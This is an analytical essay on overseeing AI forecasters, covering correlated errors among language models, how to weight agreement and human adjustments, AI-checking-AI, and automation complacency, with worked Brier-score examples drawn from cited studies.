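Astral Codex Ten argues that AI forecasters have an advantage over prediction markets because they "aren't after your money". Traders may exploit a badly worded question, but a user can ask an AI to answer the question as intended. A human expert may also stick to a bad forecast to protect their reputation.

An AI is also easier to test than a human forecaster. An overseer can ask it about the same merger a hundred times, swap the names of the two companies, or add a sentence saying that its operator has bet on the deal. If the forecast changes when only the operator's interest has changed, something is wrong. Nobody could run that experiment on Andrew Left, because he would have remembered the previous question and guessed the purpose of the test.

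But these tests examine the model, and the stake belongs to the people who run it. Astral Codex Ten accepts that a company might be biased or a government might impose a bias. An operator can change the instructions after the test, show only the outputs it likes, or trade before it publishes. A bet can even be reassuring if the bettor has to hold it until the outcome is known, since a false forecast would then lose the bettor money. Auditing motives would not help with the bank, where even a disinterested forecast of 50% makes a run as likely as not.

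The AI's advantage is therefore real only when the overseer can test the same version that produces the forecasts and can examine its operator. This means asking the operator for the instructions in use, every run behind the published number, and any trades on the events being forecast. If the operator refuses, the overseer is in much the same position as Citron's readers.

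## Judging agreement among several AI forecasters

FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Astral Codex Ten finds this agreement encouraging, and a donor might well treat it as three separate pieces of evidence for a figure near 8%.

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the forecasters would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Here, the agreement makes some errors less likely. If one answer were a fluke, the two would probably not be within two points of each other, and neither system seems to have badly misread the question. But suppose the right probability is 20%, because vaccine research is about to speed up. Two systems that both relied on fifty years of failed vaccines would still have agreed on about 8%.

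The superforecaster's range came from an ambiguity in the wording, which could move her answer by five points. The two AI systems' forecasts were only 1.8 points apart, so the donor would probably learn more by fixing the wording than by paying for a third AI.

### How many opinions a group is worth

Averaging forecasts helps because some errors cancel out, but an error that every forecaster makes will remain. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

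*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work. By this formula, ten forecasters with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent forecasters.

| Error correlation | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 274 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
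| 0 | 2 | 10 | 274 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A group of forecasters is never equivalent to more than 1/*ρ* independent ones, however large it is. Statistical models have the same problem as language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found a cluster of 14 statistical models of US COVID-19 cases with an average error correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 were equivalent to about 1.15 independent forecasters.

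Repeated runs of one system differ almost only by random variation. Averaging out that variation still helps, and Yuan and colleagues got a 6.6% improvement from averaging ten runs, but an eleventh run adds very little. In studies of people, averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging different people's guesses, but the gain is larger when the person reconsiders from a different premise before guessing again. An overseer could similarly ask for a second forecast about colds that starts from how long new drugs take to reach the public instead of from the history of vaccines.

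### Three forecasts of 70%

Suppose an overseer would give a company a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit, and three AI forecasters each give it 70%. If each has found a separate piece of evidence, each piece alone moves the odds from 1:1 to 7:3. Together they move the odds to 7³:3³, or 343:27, which is a probability of 93%. If all three have read the same article, the right answer is still 70%.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a simpler example. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, flips it, and gets heads. Two people who see this flip should each give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads, and so should anyone who hears both forecasts. If each person instead saw a different flip of the same coin, and both flips landed heads, each would still say 2/3, but the right combined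 answer would be 4/5. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so the overseer has to find out what each forecaster saw.

The base rate matters as much as the overlap between the forecasters' evidence. If 90% of similar mergers close on time, an AI that gives one of them a 70% chance of doing so has found evidence that it will not. Three such forecasts, each based on separate evidence, would justify a probability of only 14%.

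The colds forecasts could therefore support very different conclusions. Suppose the two systems used entirely separate evidence. If the donor started from the 2% success rate of comparable projects, the forecasts of 7% and 8.8% would together justify an estimate of 26%. If the donor started from 50% instead, they would justify 0.7%. If the systems used much the same evidence, which seems far more likely, the donor should stay near 8%.

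### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

Extremizing means moving an average towards the nearer extreme, such as from 70% to 93%. Satopää and colleagues explain that it often helps because an average of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, since it doesn't reflect how much more the group knows than each member. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Tetlock found that strong extremizing improved the forecasts of diverse groups in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. It might turn an average of 30% into 15% or 10%, which is roughly right if two or three forecasters each moved from 50% to 30% on separate evidence.

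Extremizing is right when the forecasters have different evidence and their average has moved from the starting point towards the nearer extreme. The merger example fails the second condition because the average of 70% is below the starting point of 90%, so pushing the average up to 93% would be a serious mistake.

A later (2021) model by Satopää and other co-authors helps distinguish the reasons for adjusting a forecast by splitting differences in accuracy into bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the part that doesn't. Averaging reliably reduces noise, but *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) points out that it doesn't necessarily reduce bias or add information. If three AIs are too high by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, their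 average is still 11 points too high, and the remedy is to correct for the bias. Extremizing makes sense when each forecaster has only part of the information.

Two systems with similar scores may need different remedies. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the 2021 model to compare versions of an AI forecaster trained with different scoring rules. Training with the Brier score improved accuracy mainly by adding information, while training with a logarithmic score also removed a good deal of noise.

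Language models may need extremizing for another reason, which applies even to a single forecast. Alur and colleagues found that their forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, perhaps 60% for an event with an 85% chance. The Bridgewater system corrects for this before it reports a number, so an overseer who repeats the correction will go too far. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% into 84%, but doing it twice gives 97%. The overseer should ask the vendor what adjustments the system already makes.

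The overseer can also test extremizing without knowing why it might be needed, by taking past questions on which all the systems gave about 70% and counting how often the events happened. If they happened 85% of the time, extremizing would have helped. It takes about 65 independent questions to reliably tell 85% from 70%.

### Why AI forecasters make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although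 Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how strongly AI models' forecasting errors correlate. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 resolved Metaculus questions without searching the web, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1–0.3 among people and concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

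The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors overstates how much their reasoning has in common. Spiro defines a model's error as the gap between its forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so luck counts as a shared mistake. If an event has a true chance of 50% and two forecasters typically miss that figure by 10 points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96 even if they make their mistakes independently. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.18. Even if the community's whole score was due to chance, a rough calculation leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' remaining errors. At 0.5, the three models are worth only 1.5 independent forecasters, compared with 1.2 at 0.77.

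These were older models, and Spiro could not separate possible causes such as similar training text and similar feedback from human raters. Commercial forecasters may also run on the same model. In Metaculus' survey after the spring 2026 tournament, the ten highest-ranked outside builders who replied all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

Shared search results can cause shared errors too. The winning bot, the best open-source bot and most of Metaculus' own bots got news from the same service, AskNews. Metaculus found no search provider clearly better than the others, so an overseer could probably give a second system a different provider without losing much accuracy.

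Market prices are another common source. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine were above 0.99. These correlations don't prove copying, but if two AIs have both read a price of 36%, their agreement on that figure adds little evidence that it is right. People also use market prices this way. One superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. An overseer should count the price as one piece of evidence, however many forecasters repeat it.

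### Why ten bots did better than 274

Wilson reports that the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals in the summer 2026 FutureEval tournament, scoring −0.26 points per question, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −12.08 is like giving the true outcome a 44% probability when the professionals gave it 50%.

Correlated errors alone can't explain this drop, because adding equally good bots that make the same mistakes would leave the team about as accurate as before. The larger team must have included worse bots. Metaculus takes the median on yes-or-no questions, so the majority determines the answer even if the best bots disagree with it. In the spring tournament, over a third of the bots were Metaculus' own, which all used the same prompt.

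In the spring results, teams of two to ten bots did best, scoring around −2, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone. Larger teams did worse, with the decline levelling off at about 50 bots. Metaculus chose the bots for each team by their scores on other questions, so luck on the test questions did not help a bot get selected.

An overseer choosing a small team should look for forecasters that are both accurate and different. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one. The best team used four of the models. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but replacing it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where constant 50% guesses score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1,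 because those two made similar forecasts. The researchers work for Mantic, a forecasting company, and they picked the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so these figures are only indicative.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used much more data from ForecastBench. In 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model when their forecasts were combined using weights learned from separate questions. The groups averaged about 70 pairs each, so the best pair may have done well partly by luck. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

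### Whether AIs can check AIs

If AIs make many of the same mistakes, one AI's approval of another's forecast may be weak evidence that the forecast is right. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their answers wrong whenever they were right and it wasn't. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use an older, trusted AI to check a better one.

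Overseers can't rely on a majority vote among AIs to identify the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%). When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Checking works better when the checker looks for new evidence. Alur and colleagues asked a language model to combine several forecasts into one. It gave too much weight to outliers and did substantially worse than a simple average. When they instead told a supervising model to find where the forecasts disagreed and search for facts that could settle the differences, it did better than the average. In the merger example, a checker that opens the regulator's website is more useful than one that reads the first AI's reasoning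 and finds it convincing.

The value of a checker's approval depends on which errors it misses. Suppose 10% of forecasts contain a serious error, and the checker approves 90% of sound forecasts. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Serious errors the checker misses | Chance of a serious error after approval | Chance of a serious error after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 70%, because it shares the forecaster's blind spots | 8.0% | 25% |

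If the checkers share blind spots, approval barely lowers the original 10%, but an objection is still worth investigating. An overseer can estimate the miss rate by planting errors, such as a report about the wrong company, in copies of the research. Some should be mistakes people have found in real forecasts, since an AI asked to invent errors may think only of ones it can catch. If one checker misses 20 of 100 planted errors, the overseer should test a second checker on those 20, because one that catches 80% of errors in general might catch only five of them.

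### What a second system adds

Resolved questions can show whether a second forecaster is worth having. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the two systems' Brier scores on the same questions, and let *D* be the average squared difference between their forecasts. The Brier score of their simple average is exactly

(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/2 − *D*/4.

This is an example of a general rule that Aitchison and colleagues use. A group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus a term for how much they disagree, which doesn't depend on the outcome. For the two colds forecasts, that term is 0.00008, so averaging them could hardly improve the donor's score.

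Giving some weight to a weaker second system can improve the forecast only if *D* is larger than the gap between the two systems' Brier scores. The table shows this for two invented systems with scores of 0.080 and 0.090.

| Typical difference between forecasts | Simple average | Best weight on the weaker system | Score at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.084 | 0% | 0.080 |
| 10 points | 0.083 | 0% | 0.080 |
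| 15 points | 0.079 | 28% | 0.078 |
| 20 points | 0.075 | 38% | 0.074 |

If the systems typically differ by 10 points, the overseer should use the better one alone. If they typically differ by 20 points, the weaker system is well worth including. Random disagreement would not be enough, because the weaker system must still score 0.090 while differing that much. The overseer should choose how to weight the two systems on one set of questions and test that weighting on another. Confirming gains of this size may take several hundred questions.

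The overseer must still decide whether the past results apply to the current case. Two systems that usually differ may both have relied on the same banker's rumour this time, and the overseer can check for this by comparing their source lists.

The overseer also has to decide how much disagreement matters. On the treaty between the United States and China, the two systems gave 1% and 2.2%. The difference would hardly affect a Brier score, but a campaign that values its work in proportion to the chance of a treaty would value it more than twice as highly at 2.2% as at 1%. On the colds question, a donor who would give at any probability above 5% can act on either forecast.

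## Deciding whether to change the AI's number

A weaker AI or a person can improve a stronger AI's forecast if their mistakes differ enough from the stronger AI's. Suppose an AI gives a merger a 70% chance of closing on time, and an overseer who has read much the same news thinks 50%. Moving the forecast to 65% could make it better or worse, depending on how accurate each is and how often they make the same mistakes.

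### The best weight on a person's estimate

Let σA be the size of the AI's typical error, σH the size of the overseer's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. An error here is the distance from the probability that a fully informed forecaster would give, not from the outcome. Suppose neither is consistently too high or too low, and the overseer gives weight *w* to their own estimate and 1 − *w* to the AI's. Error then adds this much to the expected Brier score:

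*w*²σH² + (1 − *w*)²σA² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσAσH.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

*w* = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH).

The denominator is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always agree. The numerator is positive only if ρ is below σA/σH. In the table, the AI typically misses by 10 percentage points and the overseer by 15, so the limit on ρ is 0.67. Using the AI's forecast alone adds 0.0100 to the score.

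| Error correlation | Best weight on the overseer | Added at that weight | Added by a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.0069 | 0.0081 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.0087 | 0.0104 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.0099 | 0.0126 |
| 0.8 | −24% | 0.0095 | 0.0141 |

A negative weight moves the forecast away from the overseer's estimate. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula would change the AI's 70% to about 75% in response to the overseer's 50%. The two tend to err in the same direction, with the overseer making the larger error, so the overseer's estimate is some evidence of which way the AI has erred. Using that evidence requires a precise estimate of the correlation, and an overseer without one should keep the 70%.

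Nobody can observe these errors directly, but the overseer can estimate *w* from resolved questions. If the overseer's Brier score is worse than the AI's by *G*, and *D* is the average squared difference between their forecasts, then

*w* = ½ − *G*/(2*D*).

Luck affects both scores equally on average, so it cancels out of *G*. In the table's example, *G* is 0.0125. At that value, the overseer's estimate should get a weight of about 23% if the two forecasts typically differ by 15 points, and no weight if they typically differ by only 9.

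The gain from blending is too small for one person to confirm. With a correlation of 0.3, the best blend improves the score by 0.0013, and detecting that reliably would take about 6,000 resolved questions. An overseer who handles twenty forecasts a month would need about 25 years.

### A weaker forecast that improves a stronger one

A forecaster's standalone accuracy is its score when used alone, and its added value is how much it improves an existing forecast. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) measured both on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. They asked four language models for their own forecasts without showing them the existing forecast or letting them search.

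The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, after a correction for calibration, but combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the score by 3.35%, from 0.0757 to 0.0732. The gain was largest where the existing forecast came from few people. In the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation, the models' forecasts received a combined weight of 20%, compared with 3% in the busiest quarter. A busy market's forecast probably already reflects most of what a second forecaster knows, and the same may be true of a forecast from an AI that has read 212 sources.

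Tiwari and colleagues then showed the models the existing forecast before asking for their own. The models' own scores improved from 0.102 to 0.098 because they moved towards a better forecast. The average gap between the two forecasts shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 7.2. But the value the models added fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An overseer who looks at the AI's number first may similarly make a better estimate that is less useful for correcting the AI.

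The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting which questions they would beat the existing forecast on. Their past results against such forecasts were a better predictor, ranking a win above a loss 68% of the time. If the same is true of people, overseers should trust their own track records more than how sure they feel.

In this study the AI was correcting people and markets, whereas an overseer would be correcting the AI. The models were also fairly old and were answering questions about the past, so they may have remembered some outcomes. The gain was about as large on 1,173 later questions, at 0.0023, but the margin of error included zero.

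### When the quality of a forecast is unknown

An overseer may not have the numbers the weighting formula needs. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider someone who knows how accurate their own forecasts are and can compare them with an AI's, but has seen too few outcomes to know how accurate the AI is. They ask whether this person can use the AI in a way that is sure to help at every level of accuracy the AI might have.

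If the two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, such a rule exists as long as the AI is at least slightly informative. The requirements are much stricter if the errors are positively correlated, because the AI must then be informative enough, and the person's forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the errors they share. If the person knew how good the AI was, almost any new information in its forecasts would be useful.

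A simplified example shows why. An overseer typically misses by 15 points. An AI new to the field typically misses by either 10 or 30, and the overseer doesn't know which. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, giving the AI a weight of 10% improves on the overseer's own forecast in both cases. If the correlation is 0.8, any weight that improves the forecast in one case makes it worse in the other, so the only safe choice is to ignore the AI.

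Many overseers have the opposite problem, because the AI has hundreds of scored forecasts and they have none. The same mathematics applies with the roles swapped. An overseer who reads the same news as the AI and has never scored their own forecasts can't be sure that giving their own estimate any weight will improve the forecast.

Byun and Wilder found that the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.963. This figure includes luck, as does the 0.77 that Spiro found among AI models, so it overstates what GPT-5 and the humans have in common. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always guessing 50%, which suggests a problem with the data or an unusual scale. Telling GPT-5 to argue against the obvious view cut the correlation to about 0.5, but combining its forecasts with the human ones still hardly helped.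 On predictions of 43 social science experiments, the correlation started at 0.22, and the same instruction made it negative. Combining the forecasts then reduced the error by about 6%.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists study these choices by asking for an estimate, showing an adviser's estimate, and letting people revise. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that they move:

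(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An overseer who starts at 50%, sees the AI's 70% and settles on 58% has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

That is close to the average. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that, on average, people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

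Researchers often treat 50% as the rational weight to give advice, which is right for two equally accurate forecasters with independent errors. A more accurate adviser should get more weight. In the example where the AI's typical error is 10 points, the overseer's is 15, and the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the overseer should move 77% of the way to the AI's forecast. Moving only 39% of the way adds 0.0120 to the Brier score, much less than ignoring the AI (0.0225) but more than copying it (0.0100).

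An average weight can also hide very different habits. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, family doctors gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54, but ignored it completely in 29% of their responses. Such habits affect accuracy. If the overseer in the example copied the AI on a random 39% of questions and ignored it on the rest, the average weight would still be 0.39, but the amount added to the score would rise from 0.0120 to 0.0176. Switching between copying the AI and ignoring it works only for someone who can tell when the AI is wrong.

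It is less clear whether people resist advice because it comes from a machine. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion", which found that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. But in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, whether they were forecasting the popularity of songs or who would find whom attractive. Researchers asked to predict these results expected the reverse.

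A later analysis of 163 studies, which MIT also describes, suggests that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Forecasting a merger should meet both conditions. But Logg and colleagues found that the preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had forecasting expertise. Both apply to a typical overseer. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews experiments from 2020 onwards and concludes that neither aversion to algorithms nor appreciation of them explains the results. People sometimes neglect useful systems because the systems are opaque or threaten their autonomy, and sometimes rely too much on bad ones.

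*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) studied an eight-month geopolitical forecasting tournament in which some participants saw statistical models' forecasts. It estimated that these participants gave their own views 86% of the weight, and that only the best forecasters relied on the models when the models were likely to do well. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave their own AI assistant a weight of 0.41 and a human expert 0.44. People may have become more willing to listen to machines, but the two studies used different tasks and methods, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

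### What people and AI achieve together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

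In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI judging whether hotel reviews were fake was right 73% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

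A simpler habit, always moving 39% of the way from one's own forecast to the AI's, could produce much the same pattern. Someone who does this and typically misses by 15 points, while the AI misses by 10, will do worse than the AI, as in the example above. If the accuracies are reversed, the same habit adds 0.0093 to the score, which is better than the 0.0100 the person's own forecast would add. Many of the experiments involved choices between categories rather than probabilities, so this can be only part of the explanation. If it is right, some of the loss comes from using the same weight regardless of who is better, and an overseer can fix that without learning to spot the AI's mistakes.

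These experiments date from before July 2023, and most gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants learned whether they had been right in only ten. In studies that explained the AI's advice and also revealed the outcomes, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. In studies that gave explanations without outcomes, they did worse by 0.31. No study varied the feedback at random, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. Still, explanations may be of little use to an overseer who never finds out which ones were right.

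More recent experiments show that AI assistance improves people's forecasts, but they don't show that people can improve the AI's own forecasts. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. People with one of two advanced assistants were 24–28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. One of the advanced assistants was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates, yet it still helped. The gains depended heavily on one unusual question. Without that question, they were 41% for the overconfident assistant's better-designed counterpart and 29% for the overconfident assistant.

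People and machines can also combine their forecasts in a market. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people trade alongside algorithms on whether 30 scientific findings would hold up when repeated. The mixed markets matched or beat algorithm-only markets in most fields, but not in marketing or education. Each field had only five findings, and the algorithms were much simpler than today's AI forecasters. An advantage of this design is that no single person decides how much the machine's forecast should count.

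### A pilot study with four very different results

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) compared people who forecast alone with people who used AI. The pilot study recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. Each team discussed ten of 30 live Polymarket questions, and each member then gave their own forecast. After the sessions, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. The table gives their Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always saying 50% would score 25.

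| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer ("Automators") | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used AI to check a prior guess ("Validators") | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI ("Cyborgs") | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

This group's 3.8 is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes people can improve on AI. It beats every model in the study, the best of which scored 4.6. But it doesn't beat the market's 3.5, although Ming writes that the group "matched or exceeded" the market. The study also didn't fix the time between people's forecasts and its recording of the market price.

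The groups of nine are very small, and each could come from as few as three teams. Teammates answered the same questions and talked to each other, so three teams would provide much less evidence than nine independent forecasters. A bigger problem is that Ming did not assign people to ways of working, so the study can't show that reasoning back and forth with an AI caused the good scores. The people who worked that way also scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives, and may have done well for other reasons. Ming acknowledges these limits and is preparing a larger study that will assign ways of working where possible.

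Another result is hard to explain. People who adopted the AI's answers should have scored about as well as the AI, but they scored 10.4, while the worst model scored 7.1 (lower is better). They must often have changed the AI's numbers or been given harder questions.

Averaging over all 42 people who had AI avoids the sorting problem. Their average was about 13.6, slightly better than the 14.7 of people without AI but far worse than the AI alone. This is the safest lesson from the study, and it fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

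Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. More of them reasoned back and forth with it (30%, compared with 21%), and those who did scored 4.2. But those who would otherwise have copied the AI scored 14.9, no better than people without AI. Almost everyone disliked the model. Withholding the AI's number may encourage some people to think, but it leaves the others with worse forecasts.

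### A procedure for making changes

The evidence suggests leaving the AI's forecast alone unless the overseer has a specific reason to change it. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their results were promising but too few to be conclusive. In forecasting, a sensible division is for the AI to supply the number and for the overseer to look for what it has missed:

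1. Before looking at the AI's forecast, write down an estimate.
2. Look at the forecast and its sources, and name in one sentence a fact that the AI lacks. If there isn't one, keep the AI's number.
3. Give the AI the fact and rerun the forecast. If that isn't possible, move the number by an amount set in advance.
4. Record the first estimate, the AI's number, the changed number and the reason.
5. When the question resolves, score all three numbers.

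The first estimate need only take a couple of minutes, and the overseer can make one for just a random sample of questions. Its main use is to show, through *G* and *D*, whether the overseer's unaided judgment deserves any weight. Tiwari and colleagues' results are a good reason to write the estimate down before seeing the AI's number, because a forecast made afterwards would make the overseer's judgment look better than it is.

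In this procedure, the AI's number is the default, and the overseer needs a fact to move away from it. The people in Ming's study who used AI to check a prior guess, and scored 31.7, did something similar, but according to Ming they used the AI to firm up their own reasoning, so their guess remained the default. Nobody has tested this exact procedure, so it is only a reasonable guess that the difference is enough to avoid their mistake.

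Setting the amount in advance stops overseers from changing the number by as much as they like. For the regulator's letter, the amount comes from past mergers, which support dividing the odds by six, taking 70% to 28%. For facts without such a history, the team could agree on a standard step, such as halving or doubling the odds. The table shows how much each choice adds to the expected Brier score when a fact turns out to be as important as the letter, and when it turns out to be irrelevant.

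| Forecast after the change | If the fact is as important as the letter | If it means nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (no change) | 0.176 | 0 |
| 54% (odds halved) | 0.067 | 0.026 |
| 28% (full correction) | 0 | 0.176 |

Halving the odds does better than leaving the forecast alone if at least one such fact in five is as important as the letter. The full correction does better than halving the odds only if about seven in ten are that important. An overseer who has found a relevant fact but can't say how much it matters should therefore halve the odds.

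Overseers can use the log to check whether their changes help. If each change improves the forecast by as much as the letter did, about 36 resolved cases are enough to show that the changes help, compared with 6,000 for blending. A team that handles a hundred forecasts a month and changes one in twenty would make 36 changes in about seven months, though it would then have to wait for the outcomes. Changes based on weaker facts would take longer to check. Scoring each kind of reason separately helps, because letters from regulators might improve forecasts while rumours from colleagues make them worse.

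This log is a better guide than an overseer's impressions. Berger, Burton and colleagues warn that people learn badly from noisy or delayed feedback, and forecasting outcomes are often both. An overseer who cut the forecast for an on-time merger from 70% to 28% will feel vindicated if it is late, but the merger had a 30% chance of being late even if 70% was right.

A new overseer has no track record. The system that Tiwari and colleagues built leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved, and overseers could likewise wait that long before letting their own unaided estimates change the AI's number. They needn't wait that long to act on a well-documented fact, such as a professor's broken leg.

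### Acting only when the person and the AI disagree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach. A person and an AI independently answer a yes-or-no question. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

In tests on six existing datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting, the method was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six.

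Suppose, for example, that the AI is right 85% of the time, each person is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI and the first person disagree on 36% of questions, and the AI is right on about 71% of those. The second person is right on only 70% of them, so letting that person decide lowers overall accuracy from 85% to 84.7%. The loss is larger if the second person tends to make the same mistakes as the first. The method makes sense where the law or public trust requires a person to approve every decision, but the organisation should know that it may reduce accuracy.

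Yes-or-no answers also discard much of the information in a probability. Forecasts of 49% and 51% count as a disagreement, while 51% and 99% count as agreement. An overseer could instead look for large gaps between the two forecasts, such as at least 30 percentage points. If their typical errors are 10 and 15 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.3, about one question in twenty would have a gap that large.

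A large gap between the overseer's estimate and the AI's is a good reason to investigate but a weak reason to side with the overseer. In this example the best weight on the overseer's estimate is still 23%, so a gap of 30 points would justify moving the AI's forecast only about 7 points toward it. The change can be much larger if the overseer turns out to have a fact that the AI lacks, but the AI's number should stand if the overseer had misread the question.

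Disagreement also doesn't reveal what the person and the AI have both missed. If the regulator's letter is unopened, both may keep forecasting 70%, and a rule that requires a review only when they disagree won't lead anyone to read it.

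## Staying alert when the forecaster is nearly always right

An overseer is less likely to look for an unopened letter after fifty sound forecasts from the AI. If 2% of the AI's forecasts contain a serious error, such as a missed letter or a report about the wrong company, an overseer who handles twenty forecasts a month will meet one such error every two and a half months on average. Checks on the other forecasts will find no serious error, and each makes the next check seem less worthwhile.

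A forecaster that errs once in fifty forecasts needs less checking than one that errs once in five, so some reduction in checking is sensible. Overseers become complacent when they check less than the remaining errors warrant.

### How reliable machines weaken checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. So people may miss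 a machine's failures because they think they know how it behaves, as well as because it is accurate. When watching the system was their only task, people were very good at catching its failures, however reliable it was.

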